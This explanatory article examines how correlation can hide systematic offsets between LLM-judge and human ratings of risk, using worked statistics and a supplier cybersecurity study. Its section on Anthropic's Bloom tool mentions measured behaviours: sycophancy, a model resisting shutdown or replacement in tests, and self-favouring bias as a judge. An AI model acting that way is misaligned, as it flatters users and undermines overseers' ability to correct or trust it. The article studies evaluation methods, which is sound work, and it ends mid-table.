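# Why correlation alone can hide systematic bias when comparing model and human ratings of risk

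## How a model's risk ratings are checked against people's

A risk rating is a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, that records how risky or harmful someone judges a case to be. Security analysts rate suppliers this way, and safety reviewers rate chatbot replies. In recent years, organisations have begun to give part of this work to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that scores cases or texts in place of human raters, or alongside them, is called an LLM judge or autograder. Before relying on its scores, careful users compare them with scores people gave the same cases. They usually summarise the comparison with a correlation coefficient, a single number for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The correlation can be high even if the model rates every case lower than people do, or every case higher. Researchers therefore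 disagree about what a study should report besides the correlation, or instead of it.

### Why use a model, and for what

The case for LLM judges rests mostly on volume and cost. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives the invented example of a researcher who grades 100 answers by hand against a rubric, a written guide to what earns each score. The work takes her so long that she passes it to a model. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, measures the saving. Its non-expert graders needed about five hours for 47 school essays and about four hours for 48 biology answers. In several cases the best autograder came at least as close to the experts' scores as these people did, for less than a thousandth of the time and money.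 Only three people graded each set, so the comparison of accuracy is weak evidence, but the difference in cost is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were well off.

Two of the main uses of risk ratings are ranking and flagging. In ranking, a reviewer with time for fifty cases picks the fifty with the highest scores. In flagging, an organisation sets a threshold, say 8 out of 10, and sends every case at or above it to a person. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (Apollo Research, 2026) separates these uses because finding the worst cases requires only the right order, while a score that triggers a review has to be at the right level.

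Risk ratings are also used to estimate how common or severe a harm is across a whole population of cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency. Any such estimate depends on the rater's threshold for counting something as a sign.

### The steps of a validation study

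A validation study compares the model's ratings with people's on a sample before anyone relies on the model to rate the rest. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) ran a small one in cybersecurity, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*.

The first step is to choose the items to be rated. Pinto and colleagues wrote 18 short scenarios, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security practices from the Center for Internet Security. The rater plays an analyst at a medium-sized company who reads a question to a business partner and the partner's answer. In the software scenario, for instance, the partner reports that its inventory covers about 85% of the software it runs and that staff update the list by hand. Most of the answers are reassuring with occasional weak points, because the researchers found that partners tend to answer this way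 in real assessments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* (2026), advises evaluators to validate a judge on a representative sample, and 18 scenarios about a single imaginary company are a rather narrow one.

The next step is to set the scale, which here ran from 0 (low risk) to 10 (high risk). In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had people and models score the quality of 300 short texts from 0 to 100, and gave the models a description of each twenty-point band. A scale can also be the sum of simpler grades. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests and various models' replies to them. Three people each graded a reply between 0 (the model refused) and 1, and Dev and colleagues added the three grades to get a scale from 0 to 3. On any scale, people and models need the same instructions, because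 otherwise a gap in their scores may come from the wording of the task rather than the raters.

Then a human panel rates the items. Pinto and colleagues recruited 50 professionals through social networks, universities and companies; 32 of them held senior or expert positions. Researchers usually average the panel's ratings for each item because individuals disagree, sometimes widely, and averaging partly cancels their idiosyncrasies. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) collected three human ratings for each of 198 answers and correlated an LLM judge's ratings with the average. The judge agreed with that average better than the individual raters agreed with one another, probably because averaging had smoothed out their noise. Saying that a model agrees with people as well as people agree among themselves can therefore be unfair, because the model is compared with an average while the people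 are compared with other individuals.

The model rates the same items, preferably without access to the human scores. It often rates them several times, because a language model's output is partly random. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports guidance from Google that scores can vary between runs even when the text does not change. Tiwari ran each judge three times on every text and averaged the results. Pinto and colleagues ran each of five models five times, in separate conversations, and also averaged the results. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek's V3.1, all from 2025 and since superseded.

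Each item has a pair of ratings, one from the model and one from the panel. For the software scenario, the panel averaged 5.5, ChatGPT 5 averaged 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5.8. The statistics for each model are calculated from 18 such pairs. This method assumes that people are the standard, which is open to dispute. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that the correlation depends heavily on which human panel a study uses.

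### From pairs to a correlation

Write hᵢ for the panel's average rating of item i, mᵢ for the model's rating of the same item, and n for the number of items. The mean is the ordinary average:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

and likewise m̄ for the model. The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their mean. To get it, take each rating's distance from the mean, square the distances, add them up, divide by n − 1 and take the square root:

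sₕ = √[ Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² / (n − 1) ]

with sₘ for the model. (The sign Σ means "add up over all items".) The covariance uses the same distances but multiplies the panel's by the model's:

cov(h, m) = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / (n − 1)

A product is positive when both raters put the item above their own mean, or both put it below. It is negative when one goes above and the other below. A large positive covariance therefore means that the two sets of ratings tend to move together. Its size also depends on the scale, though, so that the same ratings written out of 100 instead of 10 would give a covariance a hundred times larger. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, removes this dependence by dividing by the two standard deviations:

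r = cov(h, m) / (sₕ × sₘ)

The correlation r always lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the pairs fall exactly on a rising straight line and −1 when they fall exactly on a falling one, regardless of the line's steepness or position. When r is near 0, the pairs follow no straight line. Some authors divide by n instead of the n − 1 in these formulas, but the divisor cancels, so r is the same.

Five invented suppliers are enough to work it through.

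| Supplier | Panel (h) | Model (m) | h − h̄ | m − m̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Sum | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

Both means are 25 / 5 = 5, so the model and the panel give these suppliers the same average rating. The products add up to 26, so the covariance is 26 / 4 = 6.5. The panel's squared distances are 9, 4, 0, 4 and 9, which total 26 and give a standard deviation of √6.5 ≈ 2.55. The model's are 4, 9, 0, 1 and 16, which total 30 and give a standard deviation of √7.5 ≈ 2.74. Then r = 6.5 / (2.55 × 2.74) ≈ 0.93, a very strong correlation by the usual rules of thumb.

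Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is the same calculation on ranks. Number the suppliers from the lowest rating to the highest, once for each rater, and compute r on those numbers. The panel's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model's are 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, because the model swaps A and B. When there are no ties a shortcut gives the same answer:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between an item's two ranks. The squared differences here add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Only the order counts. If the model had given supplier E a 10 instead of a 9, every rank would stay where it was and ρ with it, whereas r would slip to about 0.91. In practice the two coefficients often lie close together. Tiwari found an r of 0.275 and a ρ of 0.258 for one judge, and 0.340 and 0.303 for the other.

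### Random error and systematic bias

In the invented example, the model disagrees with the panel on four of the five suppliers. It rates A and E one point too high and B and D one point too low, so the differences cancel. This kind of disagreement is random error. Systematic bias runs in a consistent direction and does not average out over items. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, also distinguishes random errors, which may distort any one result but balance out on average, from biases, which do not balance out.

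Collecting more ratings, the usual remedy for noise, reduces only random error. In the cybersecurity study, the ratings that individual professionals gave to the same scenario had a standard deviation of about 2.44 points on a scale of ten. If the raters err independently, the average of 50 of them has a standard error (the typical chance deviation of an average) of 2.44 / √50 ≈ 0.35 points. Two hundred raters would bring that down to about 0.17. But a tendency that all the raters share stays in the average no matter how many raters are added, and so does a model's own tendency when its repeated runs are averaged. LLaMA-3-8B, one of the judges that Tiwari tested, returned the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the texts, so there was almost no noise to remove. It still scored the texts an average of 23 points higher than the panel did, on a scale of 100.

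The simplest systematic difference between model and human ratings is a constant shift of the same number of points on every item. A systematic difference can also vary in size between items. Dubois and colleagues list patterns that earlier research had found in LLM judges, including preferences for longer answers and for text that the same model wrote. Such a preference raises the scores of some items and leaves others unchanged.

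The difference for an item is the model's rating minus the human rating, dᵢ = mᵢ − hᵢ. From here on, d stands for this difference and no longer for a difference in ranks. The mean offset is the average of these differences over all items. If it is negative, the model rates risk lower than people do on average. Tiwari subtracts in this order, as do Dubois and colleagues. On the software scenario, ChatGPT 5 differs from the panel by 5.3 − 5.5 = −0.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.8 − 5.5 = +0.3. A positive offset means a severe judge on a risk scale but a lenient one on a quality scale, which is easy to confuse when reading across studies.

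"Bias" here means a signed difference between numbers, not prejudice. Schwartz and colleagues treat the legal sense separately, in which US courts ask, for example, whether a decision treats someone less favourably because of race or sex. An LLM judge could rate every supplier two points too low without any such prejudice. It could also be prejudiced and still have a mean offset of zero, if overly high ratings for one group cancelled out overly low ratings for another.

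An offset also doesn't establish whether the model or the people are wrong. The international standards body ISO, whose definition Schwartz and colleagues quote, defines bias in terms of deviation from the truth. That definition works for a thermometer, but a supplier's riskiness seldom has a known true value, and a validation study compares one set of judgments with another.

A study can report four measures from the same pairs of model and human ratings. The correlation measures whether the model's ratings rise and fall with people's, but a constant gap between them doesn't affect it. The mean offset is how many points higher or lower the model rates risk than people do on average. Item-by-item agreement shows how far apart the two ratings of a single case are likely to be. A comparison of distributions shows whether the model spreads its scores over the scale as people do, for instance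 whether it gives high ratings as often.

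## Why correlation does not register a constant gap

The first step in calculating r is to subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores. If a model lowers its rating of every supplier by two points, its average also falls by two points, so each rating stays the same distance from the average. The subtraction therefore removes the constant gap before the model's ratings are compared with the panel's.

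### Shifting and stretching the scores

Suppose the model's ratings change from mᵢ to m′ᵢ = a + b·mᵢ. The constant a moves every rating up or down by the same amount, and b, a positive number, stretches or squeezes the ratings. The model's mean changes in the same way, to a + b·m̄. The distance of a rating from the mean is now

m′ᵢ − m̄′ = (a + b·mᵢ) − (a + b·m̄) = b(mᵢ − m̄)

and a has gone. Every distance is b times what it was, which makes the covariance with the panel b times as large and the model's standard deviation b times as large too. Since r divides the one by the other, b cancels:

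r′ = b·cov(h, m) / (sₕ × b·sₘ) = r

Writing r in terms of standardised scores shows the same thing. A standardised score, z = (x − x̄) / s, is the number of standard deviations a rating lies above or below its rater's mean, and r is the sum of the products of the paired z-scores, divided by n − 1. Each rater's standardised scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so r cannot reflect any difference between the raters' means or spreads.

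Spearman's ρ stays the same under an even wider class of changes. It depends only on ranks, and any change that keeps the order of the ratings, linear or not, keeps their ranks. A model's low ratings could move closer together and its high ones further apart, and ρ would be the same as long as no two items swapped places or became tied.

For example, the panel rated the five invented suppliers 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, and the model rated them 3, 2, 5, 6 and 9.

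| Change to the model's ratings | New ratings (A to E) | Mean offset | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 5, 6, 9 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Subtract 2 | 1, 0, 3, 4, 7 | −2.0 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Halve | 1.5, 1, 2.5, 3, 4.5 | −2.5 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Square, then divide by 10 | 0.9, 0.4, 2.5, 3.6, 8.1 | −1.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Subtract 4, but stop at 0 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5 | −3.4 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Halving produces a gap that tends to grow with the risk. The gap is half a point for supplier A, four points for D and three and a half for E. This is arguably worse than a constant gap, because the two most dangerous suppliers get the most misleading scores, yet r is still 0.93. Squaring makes the relationship curved, so r falls slightly while ρ stays the same.

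The last row shows a case the algebra doesn't cover. A real scale has ends, and the model can't give a rating below 0. Its lowest ratings collect there, so the change is no longer a pure shift and r falls, though only from 0.93 to 0.90 for a drop of 3.4 points. ρ rises, because A and B, which the model had in the wrong order, are now tied. A large enough offset can therefore change a correlation, but the change is small and may be an increase even though the bias has grown.

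More data does not help, because a constant gap cancels exactly at any sample size. A significance test on r does not help either, because it only checks whether the two sets of ratings are related. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, the medical statisticians Bland and Altman (1986) pointed out that such a relation is unsurprising when both methods are meant to measure the same thing. They were criticizing the practice, common in medicine at the time, of reporting r as evidence that a new instrument agreed with an old one. They gave the example of skinfold calipers, which pinch a fold of skin and so measure two thicknesses of fat. Halving the readings gives numbers that correlate perfectly with the originals, but the two sets cannot be mixed because one is twice the other.

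Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, used simulated data to show that correlation does not register a constant shift. They generated 100 true values and two noisy measurements of each, and found r = 0.86 between the measurements. When they added 2.0 to every value in one set of measurements, r was still 0.86. They also took a published comparison of two bone density scanners, in which r was 0.98, and drew the line where the points would lie if the scanners agreed. Nearly all the points fell on one side of it.

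LLM judges can show the same pattern. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge and 16 human experts scored the quality of justifications from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' average was 0.915, but the judge's mean score was 3.30 and the experts' was 4.45. Across all the dimensions it scored, the judge was within one point of the human mean in most cases, which the paper describes as acceptable in practice. On justification quality, however, the average gap was 1.15 points on a scale that spans only four.

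### The study of 18 supplier scenarios

The cybersecurity study that Pinto and colleagues published in May 2026 is a good example because they printed every model's average rating of every scenario next to the panel's, so anyone can redo their calculations and do new ones.

The company in the scenarios holds sensitive customer data and is about to give a business partner access to its network. The 50 professionals rated the partner's answers from 0 to 10 in an online form, without outside help. Half had at least ten years' experience. Only 21 worked in information security, and most of the others worked elsewhere in IT. The five models received the same context and answers. Before the main test, Pinto and colleagues checked that the models could tell a good partner from a bad one, using versions in which the partner answered "yes" to everything, "no" to everything, or a mixture. All five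 rated these sensibly. The researchers did not refine the prompt to improve the models' ratings, so a better prompt might give different numbers.

Eight of the 18 scenarios are below, with the average of the five models.

| Scenario | Models' average | Panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware inventory | 1.18 | 3.70 | −2.52 |
| 2. Software inventory | 4.26 | 5.50 | −1.24 |
| 4. Secure configuration | 1.28 | 3.70 | −2.42 |
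| 5. User accounts | 1.10 | 2.90 | −1.80 |
| 7. Vulnerability management | 2.58 | 4.50 | −1.92 |
| 14. Awareness training | 3.52 | 3.80 | −0.28 |
| 15. Suppliers and third parties | 3.14 | 4.00 | −0.86 |
| 18. Penetration testing | 1.52 | 3.30 | −1.78 |
| Mean of all 18 | 1.94 | 3.60 | −1.66 |

The models' average is below the panel's in all 18 scenarios, by 1.66 points on average, yet the correlation between the two is 0.81. A reader who saw only the correlation would probably conclude that the models judge suppliers much as professionals do. The panel's averages only run from 2.9 to 5.5, so the gap is more than half as large as that range. Paired t-tests confirmed that chance variation between scenarios could hardly explain a gap this large.

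The gap isn't perfectly constant, but it has the same direction in all 18 scenarios. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the models perform better on external risks, such as third parties, than on internal ones, such as inventories of assets. The table supports this only in part. The hardware inventory has the largest gap, although the partner had listed about 98% of its assets. But the software inventory has the third smallest gap, and the smallest is for awareness training, which is also internal. With only 18 scenarios, it may be better not to try to explain the variation.

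Pinto and colleagues describe 0.81 as the mean correlation of the five models, but it is the correlation of their averaged ratings. The five separate coefficients average 0.76. Averaging partly cancels the errors specific to each model, so 0.81 overstates the correlation to expect from a single model, which is what a company would probably use. Averaging does not cancel the offset, because all five models are off in the same direction. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes the general point that combining judges, or reporting how well they agree, addresses the variation between them but not the biases they share.

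Taken one at a time, the models look like this:

| Model | Mean rating | Mean offset | r with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | −1.91 | 0.86 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | −0.68 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | −1.73 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | −2.10 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | −1.87 | 0.63 |

A company that chose its judge by correlation would pick Gemini, whose ratings averaged almost two points below the panel's. ChatGPT's correlation is only slightly lower, and its average gap is about a third as large. Of the 90 ratings (five models, 18 scenarios each), only three are higher than the panel's, two from ChatGPT and one from Gemini.

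### How much of the disagreement r reflects

We can calculate exactly how much of the disagreement in these data comes from the offset and how much from imperfect correlation. We measure disagreement as the mean squared difference, which is the average of dᵢ² across items, where dᵢ is the difference for each item. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling and gives large differences more weight.

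The first step splits off the offset. The average of any set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. So

mean of dᵢ² = d̄² + variance of d

where d̄ is the mean offset. (For this to hold exactly, variances and standard deviations have to use n as the divisor instead of n − 1.) The variance of a difference between two quantities is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is r × sₘ × sₕ:

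variance of d = sₘ² + sₕ² − 2·r·sₘ·sₕ

Subtracting 2·sₘ·sₕ and adding it back turns the first part into a square:

variance of d = (sₘ − sₕ)² + 2·sₘ·sₕ·(1 − r)

Put together, this gives

mean of dᵢ² = d̄² + (sₘ − sₕ)² + 2·sₘ·sₕ·(1 − r)

The first term is the offset, and the second is the difference between the raters' spreads. The third, which is the only one that contains r, is what remains because their ratings don't follow a common straight line.

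The formula comes from fields that compare simulations with measurements. Kobayashi and Salam (2000), in *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components*, proposed it as a replacement for the usual correlation and regression, partly because its three terms add up to the total. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, used it for models that predict river flow. They expressed each term as a share of the total and pointed out that very different combinations of the three can produce the same total.

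For the 18 scenarios, the ratings that Pinto and colleagues published give an offset of −1.657, standard deviations of 0.877 for the models' average and 0.601 for the panel, and r = 0.814. The terms are then:

| Term | Calculation | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | (−1.657)² | 2.74 | 91% |
| Difference in spread | (0.877 − 0.601)² | 0.08 | 2.5% |
| Imperfect correlation | 2 × 0.877 × 0.601 × (1 − 0.814) | 0.20 | 6.5% |
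| Total | | 3.02 | 100% |

Averaging the 18 squared differences directly also gives 3.02. The square root is 1.74, so the typical disagreement is about 1.7 points.

The correlation coefficient, which studies report most often, thus reflects about 6% of the disagreement in this study. If the models' ratings had correlated perfectly with the panel's (r = 1), with means and spreads unchanged, the mean squared difference would have fallen only from 3.02 to 2.82. Raising every model rating by 1.66 points instead would have reduced it to 0.27 and left r at 0.81.

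Gemini has a higher correlation with the panel than ChatGPT does, but its mean squared difference from the panel is also higher, at 4.30 compared with 0.78.

The shares should not be read too literally. Squaring gives a consistent gap of a point or two more weight than small scattered ones, so unsquared differences would give different percentages. The third term depends on the spreads as well as on r. A judge that gave nearly every supplier the same score would have a tiny third term because sₘ was close to zero, although its ratings would be useless for telling suppliers apart. The 91% applies only to these 18 scenarios and five models. In the invented example with r = 0.93, the offset was zero and so contributed nothing to the disagreement, and a reader cannot tell from r alone which of these situations applies.

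### Why r depends on which cases are in the sample

A second weakness of r, unrelated to offsets, is that its value depends on how much the cases in the sample differ from one another.

Imagine a model whose ratings follow the panel's along a straight line with some random scatter, so that m = a + b·h + e, where b is positive and e is an error with standard deviation σ, unrelated to h. Then

r = b·sₕ / √(b²·sₕ² + σ²)

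The correlation r does not depend on the constant a, but it does depend on sₕ, the spread of the panel's ratings. With b = 1 and a scatter of one point, r is 0.89 if the panel's ratings have a standard deviation of 2, about 0.71 if it is 1, and 0.45 if it is 0.5, although the model is equally accurate in all three cases. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) gives the extreme case. Among people who all have the same body mass index, the index can't explain any variation in waistline, so the correlation has to be zero.

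Bland and Altman wrote that note because researchers kept mistaking the lower correlation within a narrow range for a discovery. In a study of 150 diabetic patients, researchers found a correlation of 0.85 between body mass index and abdominal circumference. They then split the patients into bands by body mass index, found weak or no correlation in the middle bands, and concluded that measuring the waist was particularly important for patients there. When Bland and Altman split another population in the same way, the correlation was 0.82 overall and lower in every band.

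In an older study of lung function, Bland and Altman used two meters to measure how fast 17 colleagues and relatives could breathe out, and found r = 0.94 between the meters. Among those who scored below 500 litres a minute r was 0.88, and among those above it was 0.90. If r measured agreement, the meters would agree less well in both groups than they did overall, which is absurd. The meters sometimes differed by as much as 80 litres a minute, which cannot be inferred from r = 0.94. Bland and Altman had picked the participants to cover a wide range, and they noted that most researchers do the same when they compare methods, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed.

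In the cybersecurity study, much of the range comes from a single scenario, in which the partner's software inventory is incomplete and manually updated. This is the most obvious weakness in the set. The panel rated it 5.5, a full point above any other scenario, and the models also gave it their highest average rating. This scenario alone accounts for 57% of the covariance.

Without it, r falls from 0.81 to about 0.66, while the offset hardly moves, from −1.66 to −1.68. The correlation falls because the panel's ratings vary less across the remaining 17 scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.40 instead of 0.60. The scatter, which the third term of the decomposition measures in squared points, is practically the same at 0.19 instead of 0.20, so the lower r does not mean that the models agree less well with the panel on those scenarios.

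The rank correlation is less sensitive to one extreme item, because the top item gets the same rank however far ahead it is. It falls from 0.67 to 0.61. The initial value of only 0.67 suggests that the software scenario raised r considerably. The models and the panel order the other scenarios rather differently. For example, the models rate the hardware inventory the second safest of the 18, while the panel puts it among the six riskiest.

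A different choice of scenarios could also have made r larger. Pinto and colleagues wrote mostly reassuring answers. If they had also asked the panel to rate a few of the disastrous suppliers from their preliminary test, who answered "no" to everything, both the models and the people would presumably have given these suppliers very high risk ratings. The correlation might well have passed 0.9 without any model becoming better at judging an ordinary supplier.

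When a sample consists of two clearly separate groups, the overall correlation can be high even if the ratings correlate weakly within a group. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested three judges on whether pairs of database entries describe the same thing. Two human annotators gave matching pairs an average of 9.8 and non-matching pairs 1.9. The judges' rank correlations with the annotators were between 0.86 and 0.92 over all pairs, but between 0.23 and 0.41 among the matching pairs alone with some prompts. The paper suggests that the judges may be biased but acknowledges that the annotators' scores for these pairs barely varied, which is enough to lower a rank correlation. The high overall correlations mainly reflect the judges' ability to tell matches from non-matches.

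The range also complicates comparisons between human panels. Pinto and colleagues split theirs into 32 senior and expert professionals and 18 others. The models' average ratings are closer to those of the less experienced group, with an offset of −1.18 points against −1.93 for the senior group. Correlation gives the opposite ranking, at 0.60 for the less experienced group and 0.82 for the senior group. Part of this difference in correlation probably comes from range, because the senior group's average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.76 across the scenarios, compared with 0.41 for the other group. The smaller group's averages are also noisier, which would lower its correlation further even if both groups judged risk the same way.

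## The view that correlation is enough when only the order matters

Some researchers do not regard it as a fault that correlation ignores an offset between the two sets of scores. If a reviewer only needs to know which cases to read first, or a company only needs to know which of two suppliers is riskier, the level of the scores makes no difference. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of models that grade search results, states that consistent ranking matters more than agreement in raw scores. Some users also accept a model as a judge only if a coefficient such as Spearman's ρ exceeds a set value, and Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) designed their method in *Metric Match* partly for them.

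### Why a shared offset cancels

Suppose a model rates every item c points too low. The difference between its ratings of items i and j is then

(mᵢ − c) − (mⱼ − c) = mᵢ − mⱼ

and c has gone. The order of any two items, and so of the whole list, is the same whatever the offset.

The eight supplier scenarios in the table above form 28 pairs. The panel gave the hardware inventory and the secure configuration the same rating, so only 27 pairs have an order. The models' average puts 22 of them in the panel's order and 5 in the opposite order. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, is the difference between these two counts divided by the number of ordered pairs, or (22 − 5) / 27 ≈ 0.63. The share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ) / 2, or about 19%.

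An analyst with time to follow up only two of these eight answers would choose the software inventory using either set of ratings, but the other choice would be vulnerability management using the panel's ratings and awareness training using the models'. Removing the offset would not correct this mistake.

Another reason to test the order first is that a wrong order is harder to correct than a constant offset. If a model wrongly scores vulnerability management below awareness training, no adjustment that preserves the order of the scores can fix the error. Someone has to rate the cases again, with a better prompt or model. Correcting a constant offset only requires subtracting it, but its size cannot be calculated from the correlation.

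Some uses need only the order of the scores. *Augmented Relevance Datasets with Fine-Tuned Small LLMs* (2025) points out that a biased labeller may serve equally well for training a search engine if its relative scores are consistent. In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) asked 21 models pairs of questions that differed only in whether they mentioned a disability. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% lower. If the scores are whole numbers, any drop of a point counts, so a judge that scored everything one point too high would give the same count, provided no score hit the top of the scale. Correlation is a reasonable check for this purpose. It was 0.84 for the judge they chose, although the p-value of 0.001 suggests it rests on only about a dozen pairs of ratings.

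The cancellation has conditions, which Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, set out for a related problem. They studied how the software around a model affects its test scores, but the same algebra applies to judges. Write the score that judge j gives system s as

xₛⱼ = μ + aₛ + cⱼ + gₛⱼ

where μ is the overall average, aₛ is how much riskier than average the system is, cⱼ is the judge's general severity and gₛⱼ is any extra severity towards that particular system. When one judge scores two systems, μ and cⱼ cancel from the difference between them. The last term does not cancel, so a judge that is harsher on one system than on another can reverse their order. The general severity does not cancel either if different judges scored the two systems, for example because a company changed judges between last year's test and this year's.

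### People differ in level too

Nobody has defined what a 4 out of 10 means for a supplier's risk. In the cybersecurity study, the senior professionals rated the same answers about 0.75 points higher on average than their less experienced colleagues did. If people's ratings sit at different levels, it is unclear which level a model should match.

Automated scorers can differ far more. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) ran 13 open models on five collections of harmful requests, each with its own automated scorer, generating each answer once and giving it to all five scorers. For one collection, the scorers rated about 97%, 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the answers unsafe. The scorer at 97% treats almost any answer as unsafe, while the one at 12% looks for specific harmful details. A defender of correlation can fairly say that these percentages depend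 mostly on definitions, and that the scorers could agree only on the order of the models.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models because ranks discard differences in how severely scorers rate. But a constant difference in severity leaves the ranking unchanged only if it doesn't push scores up against the end of the scale. They had to leave out the scorer with a 97% unsafe rate because it barely distinguished one model from another.

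### How Anthropic checked Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name, which Anthropic released in December 2025 to measure how often a model shows an unwanted behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, such as delusional sycophancy, in which a chatbot goes along with a user's delusions. A language model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour and plays the user in conversations with the model under test. A judge then reads each transcript and scores, from 1 to 10, how strongly the behaviour appears.

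To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 candidate models score the same ones. Spearman's ρ with the hand scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's announcement, it was 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for the weakest judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison probably favours the two Claude models because, as the researchers acknowledge, they had refined their prompts on those models' failures. They also chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation. With 40 transcripts, a ρ of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.92. Even 0.74 would be decent evidence that Opus 4.1 orders transcripts much as the researchers do.

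A second test compared whole models. The researchers instructed a model to show an odd behaviour, such as flattery, and compared its scores with those of the same model without the instruction. The scores separated clearly for nine of the ten behaviours they tested. For the tenth, self-promotion, they read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. The same judge scored both versions, so a shared offset could not have produced the differences.

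The announcement also reports that absolute figures change with Bloom's settings while the ranking of models stays largely the same. The evidence comes from four Claude models and one behaviour, favouring oneself when acting as a neutral judge. Gupta and colleagues measured the stability of the ranking with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no overall agreement among them. For k rankings, the average rank correlation between pairs is (kW − 1) / (k − 1).

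| Setting varied | Rankings (k) | W | Average ρ between two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 5 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Length of conversation | 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning effort of the testing model | 4 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

"Largely the same" overstates the agreement in the last row. Sonnet 4.5 almost always ranked as the least biased, but the order of the other three models changed considerably. With only four models, one or two swaps change these figures a lot. The comparison also shows only whether Bloom's rankings agree with one another, not whether they agree with people's.

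Bloom's headline figure is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10. This rate depends on the scores themselves, not just their order. Anthropic published a rate of 0.85 for Opus 4.1 on self-preservation, for example, and many readers will take this to be how often the model resists being shut down or replaced in such tests. If the judge scored every transcript one point higher than people do, every 6 would become a 7 and count toward the rate, but ρ would not change.

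Gupta and colleagues anticipated the objection. They write that, because they use thresholds, they care less about matching the whole distribution of human scores than about the judge being well calibrated at the extremes. They sorted the 40 transcripts into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10) bands, and found that Opus 4.1's scores agreed with the human scores most consistently in the low and high bands. They also examined the few transcripts that one rater put in the low band and the other in the high band, and found no systematic error.

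This evidence is relevant because the high band begins exactly at the threshold, and it makes a very large offset unlikely. A smaller offset could still matter, because a transcript that a person scores 6 and the judge scores 7 is not a major disagreement by this standard but does change the elicitation rate. If such cases mostly went the same way, the rate would be consistently too high or too low. The researchers do not report a mean offset, which they could have calculated from the same 40 pairs. The 40 transcripts also cover 12 behaviours, and an average of three or four per behaviour is too few to show whether the judge is harsher on some behaviours than on others.

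Reporting both the rank correlation and the shift in score level takes little extra work. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on finance tasks, had two judges score the same answers. It used Spearman's ρ to compare how they ordered the answers and examined the shift in score level separately. *GYROval* (2026), which measures cultural values in language models, found that scores changed substantially between conditions while the ranking of models stayed stable. It warns that looking only at the ranking hides the change in scores.

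### Correlation across items and across systems

Bloom's ρ of 0.86 is a correlation across transcripts, but its published charts compare 16 models. A judge can agree with humans on how transcripts rank without agreeing on how models rank, and vice versa.

In this invented example, a panel and a model rate the harmfulness of three replies from each of three chatbots.

| Chatbot | Panel's ratings | Model's ratings | Panel's mean | Model's mean |
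|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 4 |
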